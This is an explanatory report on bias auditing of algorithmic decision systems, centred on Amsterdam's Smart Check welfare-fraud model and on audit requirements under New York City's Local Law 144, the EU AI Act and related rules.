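To repair the model, the city gave some training cases more influence than others, a technique called reweighting. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and more to those labelled as sound. For Western applicants it did the reverse.

The standard formula multiplies a group's share of all cases by the label's share of all cases, then divides by the share of cases with both. Suppose 300 of 1,000 training cases are non-Western, and half of the 1,000 are labeled worth investigating.

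| Training cases | Number | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 200 | 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.75 | 150 |
| Non-Western, sound | 100 | 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5 | 150 |
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.17 | 350 |
| Western, sound | 400 | 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.875 | 350 |

Before weighting, two thirds of the non-Western cases and 43% of the Western ones were worth investigating. After weighting, the share was half in both groups, so the model is less likely to associate a non-Western background with suspicion.

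Reweighting can correct a bias or create one, depending on the labels. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, it partly undoes their mistake, but if the labels were accurate, it trains the model on a false pattern. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied 3,000 simulated datasets with correct labels. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between two groups, but partly by missing more cases in the group where cases were more common. When that group was a minority, its false negative rate rose by six percentage points, which accounted for about three quarters of the apparent improvement. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the increase in missed cases.

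When a system fails to flag someone, the error matters more to that person if the flag would have led to medical care than if it would have led to an investigation. For both kinds of system, an auditor should compare each group's errors before and after a repair, because the gap between groups may have narrowed only because one group now fares worse.

The repair appeared to work in Amsterdam. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. De Koning said the project could continue "because it was fair".

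However, the gap in the false discovery rate had grown considerably. The disparity also widened for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city didn't know this because it never checked whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports checked after finding bias against parents in Rotterdam's model. The outsiders clearly added a finding, but they reported it after the project had ended.

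Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. This claim is stronger than the theorem on conflicting measures, which shows only that the measures cannot all be equal across groups when the groups' true rates differ. If better information had reduced wrong flags to 4 per 100 applicants in each group, with the correct flags unchanged, all four gaps in the earlier table would have narrowed, although the gap in false discovery rates would have shrunk only slightly, from 6.3 points to 5.9. Such an improvement is mathematically possible, though it might have been far beyond what the city's data could support.

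### The live trial

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023. He warned officials that reweighting by nationality couldn't guarantee fairness to people who belong to several groups, such as migrant women. Nobody has published a test of whether it was fair to such people, and the totals the city later gave Lighthouse Reports covered age, gender, citizenship and parenthood separately.

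The sources give different start dates for the live trial. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, the city set the date for March 2023. The register entry dates the trial from April to July, openresearch.amsterdam from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. April seems the most likely start, because both of the city's own accounts give it and March may only have been the plan. Lighthouse Reports may have counted only the months for which it had data, but that is a guess.

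It matters more whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications independently. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry supports Lighthouse Reports on the main point, because staff saw the applications only after the model had labelled them. An enforcement employee then checked whether each flagged application needed investigating. Other staff handled the rest and could still refer an application that worried them.

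Checking a flag is different from screening an application without one. The city gave staff training and written instructions so that they wouldn't trust the model too readily, but a trial designed this way can't show what staff would have decided without the model. The benefits office could still make that comparison by sending half of the applications, chosen at random, to caseworkers who screen them without the system. Each group would then have only half of the applications, so the trial would have to last longer.

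Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often. Investigations rose, although the aim had been to reduce them. The chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed.

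The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Different ways of counting could explain part of the difference between the two accounts. If investigations rise from 100 to 130 and needless ones from 55 to 68, more people face a needless investigation, but the needless share falls from 55% to 52%. Lighthouse Reports published its data, which makes its version easier to check.

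"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the gap between women and men. If the trial included 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the z-statistic would be 1.4, so the gap could easily be chance. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the relative gap would still be 22%, but the z-statistic would be 2.1, which is just significant. A trial of this size could detect a large bias but might miss a moderate one.

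### Why the results changed

The rise in investigations fairly clearly came from the makeup of the training data. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which counted as worth investigating. If exactly half did, and the scores behaved like probabilities, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case needed investigation. In a population where only 7% of cases do, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%, and the city would have needed a threshold of roughly 0.94 to require a 56% chance. The calculation is rough, since the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and not a true rate, but it suggests how a threshold that seemed cautious in the training data could flag far too many people in practice.

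Lighthouse Reports also blames a threshold that was too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The threshold may have contributed, because a threshold affects groups differently if their scores are spread differently. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those of 2021, and some of the change may have been chance.

Subjective labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation, and the same kind of judgment determined both the labels the model learned from and which of its flags counted as wrong. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some wrong flags on them would have counted as correct, and Dutch applicants would have seemed to be wrongly flagged more often. Caseworkers' own decisions also appeared to disadvantage Dutch applicants and women,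 as the model had in the live trial. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't easily fit the shadow test, where human reviewers also judged the flags but found the opposite pattern. Two investigators could have settled part of the question by separately judging the same few hundred files with names and nationalities hidden.

Gaps between groups can also change without any new software. *Applied and Filtered*, which examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment service, found that women's disadvantage in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The service's staff chose the search terms and the final shortlist but didn't record their reasons, so the auditor couldn't examine those choices. For its own trial, the benefits office should save each score, what the caseworker saw and did, and how the case ended.

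### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown a need great enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Late that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The councillors agreed the following April, after an extra technical session that two parties had requested.

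The audit arguably worked. The city tested its model, found a problem, and stopped after about 1,600 applications rather than years of full use. Amsterdam also learned that its caseworkers were biased, which it might otherwise never have measured. However, the shadow test and the repair had given the city false confidence, which became clear only when the model was used on real applicants. Some of them went through investigations they would otherwise have avoided. The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which had approved it.

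Members of the Participation Council can argue that they gave the right advice 20 months earlier and at almost no cost. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the trial. The council didn't foresee which groups would fare worse, and few people would have predicted that a repaired model would wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often. The trial also didn't prove that every such system must fail. But the council's main objection was that searching everyone's data to find a small number of frauds was out of proportion, and that objection would apply whichever group the model was biased against, and even if the false positive share were equal across groups.

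Amnesty International wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026). In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), the group argues that risk profiling threatens the presumption of innocence, and that secrecy leaves people powerless to challenge it. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that advises ministries, accepts the profiling of welfare recipients if it meets strict conditions and does not use protected characteristics such as gender.

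Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, complains instead that by stopping, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" One answer is that a single model applies the same fault to every case, while caseworkers differ and can explain themselves to an applicant. That justifies extra caution with the model, but it doesn't justify leaving the caseworkers' bias unaddressed.

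Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the city relied on a second employee checking every decision and on optional staff training. Neither measure shows whether the gap has closed. The city also reported 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, but only four complaints since 2020 mention discrimination in their description. The small number of discrimination complaints is weak reassurance, since individual applicants can rarely detect this kind of bias.

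Bias can also enter after the screening. An internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The agency's board had known of the analysis since the previous December. A trial that measures only who gets flagged would miss a difference in fines.

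All three readings can be partly right. Stopping was sound on the evidence the city had, and the council had raised a serious objection that no bias test could resolve. But van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated too, and said the council had always maintained this. The city could have defended its decision better if it had started to repair that process when it abandoned the model.

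### Setting stop conditions

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the trial had four goals: better detection of unlawful applications, a smaller proportion of false positives, less bias, and decisions that were easier to explain. None of these goals had a threshold for sufficient improvement or acceptable bias. Officials therefore had to decide what counted as failure after they had seen the results, while the project's supporters were asking for another year.

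The benefits office could agree conditions like these with its outside participants before the first live application.

| What happens | Response | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrongly flagged family can't pay its rent because the office held its payment | Pay the family that day and suspend all holds | Any caseworker or claimants' representative |
| For two weeks, the system flags over a fifth more applications than caseworkers used to | Pause the trial and check the threshold | The auditor |
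| After 500 checked applications per group, false positive rates differ by more than five points | End the trial and repair the system | The auditor |
| Caseworkers confirm nearly every flag without opening the documents | Pause the trial and retrain staff | A team leader or the auditor |
| Investigators can't agree on what counts as a wrong flag | Rewrite the definition and start the count again | The investigators |

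A serious harm to one family should be enough to stop the holds, without any statistical test. But an auditor who tests for a gap between groups every week will eventually get a false alarm, so the plan should fix the number of these checks in advance and use a stricter threshold for the early ones.

Repairs should address the cause of the fault. If the threshold is too low, reweighting the training data won't fix it. If investigators disagree about the labels, the office has to resolve the disagreement before adjusting anything else. The repaired system then goes back to the shadow test, because Amsterdam's experience suggests that a repair can move the bias to other people.

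### Who decides on release

Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city couldn't rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No trial could have met that standard, because a small gap can always go undetected. The benefits office could instead set the largest gap it will tolerate and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. With a limit of two percentage points and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, the office would need about 1,730 sound applications from each group, even if it observed no gap. Smart Check's entire trial was smaller than that. An office that can't collect that many should admit that it is accepting more uncertainty and explain why.

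The decision to release should belong to one named official who can answer for it publicly and whose job doesn't depend on the project continuing. An alderman fits better than a project manager. The auditor supplies the measurements and can declare that a condition has failed, but shouldn't decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Outside participants should see the same results as the official, and the official should receive their objections as they wrote them. An official who releases the system despite a failed condition should say so in the written reasons.

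The official also needs a fair account of the alternatives, including the caseworkers' error rates on the same measures and other uses for the money. De Zwart suggested that the city could build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague's idea of hiring more staff to contact residents in person.

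IJmker and her fellow councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month set for the trial, after the city had worked on it for years. She felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. By then the team had settled what to predict and how to define fairness, and the Participation Council had been gone for a year. The elected councillors could have debated the Participation Council's objection in spring 2022, before the city spent another year repairing the model.

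## Reporting the audit and meeting the law

Once the benefits office has decided whether to release its system, claimants, councillors and reporters can judge the decision only from what the office publishes. They need enough detail to redo the main calculations and see who disagreed. The table lists what the report should contain, with example entries.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Model 2.3 with a flagging threshold of 0.70; testing ended on 14 May |
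| Place of use | Rent support claims in four local offices, where caseworkers can hold a payment for up to six weeks |
| Data | 6,000 of last year's claims, including 1,000 chosen at random; two caseworkers judged each claim |
| Groups omitted | Religion, because the office keeps no records of it; deaf claimants, because the sample included only 12 |
| Measures, and why | False positive rate, because a needless investigation delays rent money; other measures in an annex |
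| Uncertainty | A gap of 1.4 points between migrants and citizens, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.1; 9% of claimants didn't state their nationality |
| Participants and terms | Eight claimants and five caseworkers at £20 an hour; the office paid the auditor a fixed fee |
| Dissent | Three claimants wanted a limit of one point instead of two; their reasons appear in full |
| Repairs | Developers removed the language of the form as an input; error rates for each group before and after |
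| Decision | The head of benefits postponed release because the interval extends past the two-point limit |
| Triggers for a new audit | A new version or threshold, a change in the benefit rules, a rise of a fifth in flags, or twelve months |

The version matters because a pass for model 2.3 may not hold for model 2.4 or for a new threshold. The report should give numbers of people as well as rates, preferably in a file that others can analyse. The office should keep old reports online so that readers can see whether a gap has grown.

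### Spotting a weak report

Suppose a company writes on its website: "An independent audit found our hiring tool free of bias. All impact ratios were above 0.8." A reader can't tell which jobs the audit covered, whose applications the auditor used, or how many applicants had no recorded race.

Real reports often have similar gaps. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under New York City's law on hiring software. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, and in 62% they couldn't find the job it was used for. In a few cases they couldn't find the auditor's name.

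Readers can find some faults by checking the arithmetic. An impact ratio can never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, usually because auditors had left the most selected group out of the comparison. In other tables, the selection rate didn't match the number selected divided by the number who applied.

The source of the data matters more. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of real applicants. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which makes groups look much alike whatever the real tool does. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports posted by different employers. The employers may have legitimately shared an audit, but readers couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from each employer.

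In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have had:

lowest = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and half of the applicants in the group selected most often, a ratio of 0.80. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black, the ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.20 if it selected them all. Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that all the applicants with missing demographic data belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

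Readers should also check whether the measure matches how the employer uses the tool. For software that scores applicants, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do, the ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 of those applicants might interview 14 men and 6 women, a ratio of 0.43.

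A sweeping verdict is another warning sign. One vendor's dashboard, based entirely on test data, showed every result in green. One auditor said tools had "passed" although most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. A report can be good even when its results are poor. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, and an employer that publishes a low ratio with an explanation deserves more trust than one that publishes only a verdict.

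### Four questions to ask of an audit law

An organisation can meet its legal duties with a report much less detailed than the one in the first table. Laws differ on whether anyone must audit a system before use, who may do it, what they must measure, and whether affected people have a say.

| Law or rule | Before use? | Who does it? | What must they measure? | Must affected people be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
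| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, and every year | An independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios, by sex and race | No, they only receive notice |
| EU AI Act, conformity assessment (not yet in application) | Yes | Usually the provider itself | Compliance with the Act, including checks for bias in data | No |
| EU AI Act, fundamental-rights assessment (not yet in application) | Yes, for public bodies and some companies | The organisation using the system | Nothing numerical; it describes risks to groups | Encouraged but not required |
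| Canada, federal directive | Yes | The department, with expert review of higher-impact systems | Unintended bias in data and model, with no set measure | No general right to be heard |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | Yes | The agency, with review by staff who didn't build the system | Performance and likely effects, including on civil rights | Agencies seek feedback where appropriate |
| Great Britain, public sector equality duty | No named audit, but reasonable checks | The public body, directly or through others | No set measure | No express right |

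None of them requires everything in the first table, and none gives affected people a share in the decision.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a ban on certain hiring and promotion software that hasn't had a bias audit within the past year. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. Auditors must compare results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but they don't have to compare them by age or disability.

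Under *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), auditors should normally use records of real applicants. An employer that hasn't used the tool yet has none, so it may rely on an audit of other employers' records. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on an audit of several employers' combined records if it gave the auditor its own data. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, so a bank hiring analysts could post an audit based mostly on warehouse applicants.

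Pooling data from several employers lets a vendor arrange one audit for all its customers, and it helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful test. But pooled results can hide adverse impact in individual jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics.

If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation in the published summary. A tool that nobody has used yet has no real records, so the law is least demanding about the audit before a tool's first use, which is the audit that matters most here.

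Two other rules limit what an audit can find. Auditors may not estimate applicants' race or sex, even when few applicants state them. They may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 50,000 applicants could omit a group of 900.

An employer with a bad audit result doesn't have to stop using the tool but must still obey discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces. Applicants receive at least ten business days' notice. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a right to opt out of the tool, but the city's guidance requires employers only to tell applicants how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws.

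### Whether employers comply

Few employers seem to publish audits. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found published audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications. The researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because not all such software is covered. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, is named after this problem. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet that test. An employer could give a recruiter's opinion the same weight as the score and conclude that it needs no audit.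 Employers with poor results have the strongest reason to reach that conclusion, so the published audits may look better than the unpublished ones would.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper recounts that DCWP had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

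Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. DCWP told the Comptroller that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Rejected applicants can rarely tell whether an employer should have commissioned an audit, so a system that relies on complaints will probably miss most violations.

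Enforcement may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The firm expects more aggressive investigations and advises clients to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

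### The European Union's two assessments

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to carry out a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and public benefits. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, one of which is to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the check itself. An outside organisation, known as a notified body, is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.

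The organisation that uses the system must do the fundamental-rights assessment if it is a public body, a private provider of public services, or a user of certain credit or insurance systems. Before first use, it must describe who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, and how they can complain. It doesn't have to run the model, so the assessment is closer to an impact assessment than a bias audit. The Act's preamble suggests involving independent experts and representatives of affected groups, but the Act doesn't require it.

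White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Older articles still give the original date of August 2026. The amendment itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the need for change partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements. Until December 2027, a European benefits office can release a system without either assessment, though discrimination and data protection law already apply.

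The same amendment lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems, when strictly necessary. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. A benefits office that buys its software could therefore have a legal basis for comparing ethnic groups itself, under strict safeguards.

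The Act also regulates live trials of high-risk systems before they go on the market. The provider needs approval for a test plan, must usually finish within six months, and must be able to reverse the system's decisions. Outside law enforcement, people in the trial must give informed consent. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so auditors should compare the two groups before relying on the results.

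In the student thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act is essentially a product-safety law. It regulates bias as a technical fault, while courts must still decide under other laws whether a system discriminates. This reading seems right, and it implies that an employer can't answer a discrimination claim just by pointing to a completed conformity assessment.

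### Government systems in Canada and the United States

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire that rates the system's likely impact from level I to level IV, and publishes the result. It must also test the data and the model for unintended bias. From level II upwards, qualified experts review the system, and the department publishes their review or a summary of it before launch. The experts may come from universities, other public bodies, non-profit organisations or specialist contractors. Of the rules in the table, this one comes closest to making an outside expert's opinion public early enough to affect a release, though claimants have no equivalent role.

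In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before deployment and assess their likely effects, including on civil rights. A system is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Someone in the agency who didn't build the system reviews the assessment. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

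The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that required agencies to consult affected communities about systems that could affect people's rights. Agencies now have to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate, which gives them more freedom to decide whom to ask and when.

### What the Bridges judgment requires

A court can require checks for bias even where no law mentions an audit. In 2017 and 2018, South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled for Bridges on several grounds, including the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

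The judges found that the police had never tried to check, either themselves or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable but held that it didn't release the police from their duty. They also held that having an officer check each match before acting wasn't enough, because people make mistakes in identifying faces too.

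The police had offered figures from an officer's review of the race and sex of people the system matched to the list. But the officer didn't know the race or sex of everyone else it had scanned, because the system deleted their data almost immediately. The police had counted the flags in the earlier table but not the people the system didn't flag, so nobody could calculate a false positive rate. A trial with volunteers who agreed to let auditors keep their data could have supplied the missing figures.

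The court found only that the police had done too little to check whether the software was biased, not that it was. A British benefits office should therefore be wary of a vendor that refuses to provide any evidence about bias. The judgment doesn't specify what public bodies should measure or give affected people a right to take part. It also came years after the first scans.

### California, Colorado and the approval of auditors

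California's employment rules encourage bias audits without requiring them. According to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), regulators there have made clear that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions. Under regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case, as can the quality and date of the tests and the employer's response to the results. An employer that keeps a full report will therefore be in a better position than one that keeps only a certificate.

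Belsky (2026), in *California creates independent AI auditors*, describes two California bills on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, as central to the state's effort to create independent oversight of workplace AI. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Bills can change a great deal before they become law, so an employer should check the final texts and start dates before relying on either bill to choose an auditor.

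Most places have no such scheme. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its guidance rules out anyone who helped to develop or use the tool or who has a material financial interest in the vendor or employer, but it sets no test of competence. Three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. They mention licensing or accreditation as possible ways to protect auditors' independence, and worry about "opinion shopping", in which a company tries several auditors until one gives the answer it wants.

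The EU already has an official approval process for its notified bodies. For 18 months from July 2026, its 2026 amendment lets some bodies approved under product-safety law assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, before they are approved under the AI Act.

Accreditation could keep out auditors who generate applicants' scores at random. But a costly licence would favour large firms and might exclude community groups that know more about the people affected. One solution would be to license only the person who signs off the measurements, and require that person to publish what outside participants found.

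Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering AI used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The original version required organisations that use such systems to assess the risk of discrimination every year, but not to hire an independent auditor. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. At the beginning of 2026, lawmakers were still debating whether to replace it, so the 2024 text may since have been replaced.

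### The dispute over disparate impact

Most American bias audits look for disparate impact, and the federal government now opposes making anyone liable for it. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Trump argued in the order that employers who can be sued over unequal results alone will protect themselves by taking race into account, and that doing so is itself discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The June 2026 legal opinion against the four-fifths guidelines, and the proposal to withdraw them, take the same position.

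In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including New York and California but not Colorado, took the opposite position in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that liability for disparate impact exposes hidden prejudice, removes needless barriers, and covers only unjustified harm, so an employer can defend a practice that the job requires. They add that "neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress".

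The states are right that the order leaves the statute in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue under it. State laws also remain. But federal agencies are now much less likely to investigate on an applicant's behalf.

The federal argument is stronger against some repairs than against measurement. Counting how many Black and White applicants a tool selects doesn't treat anyone differently. But pymetrics also searched for a version of each model that met the four-fifths rule. A critic could call that choosing a model by race, though a defender could reply that every applicant faces the same model and that it isn't unfair to prefer a less harmful one. An employer can reduce the legal risk by first looking for repairs that don't depend on race, such as correcting a wrong target, and by recording why it chose them.

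The dispute may also make employers reluctant to publish their audits. A report that reveals a gap between groups could help a rejected applicant sue, and fixing the gap could bring a complaint from applicants in other groups. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their audits with outside lawyers, which can keep the findings confidential. This may help an employer find and fix a fault, but applicants can't check the review.
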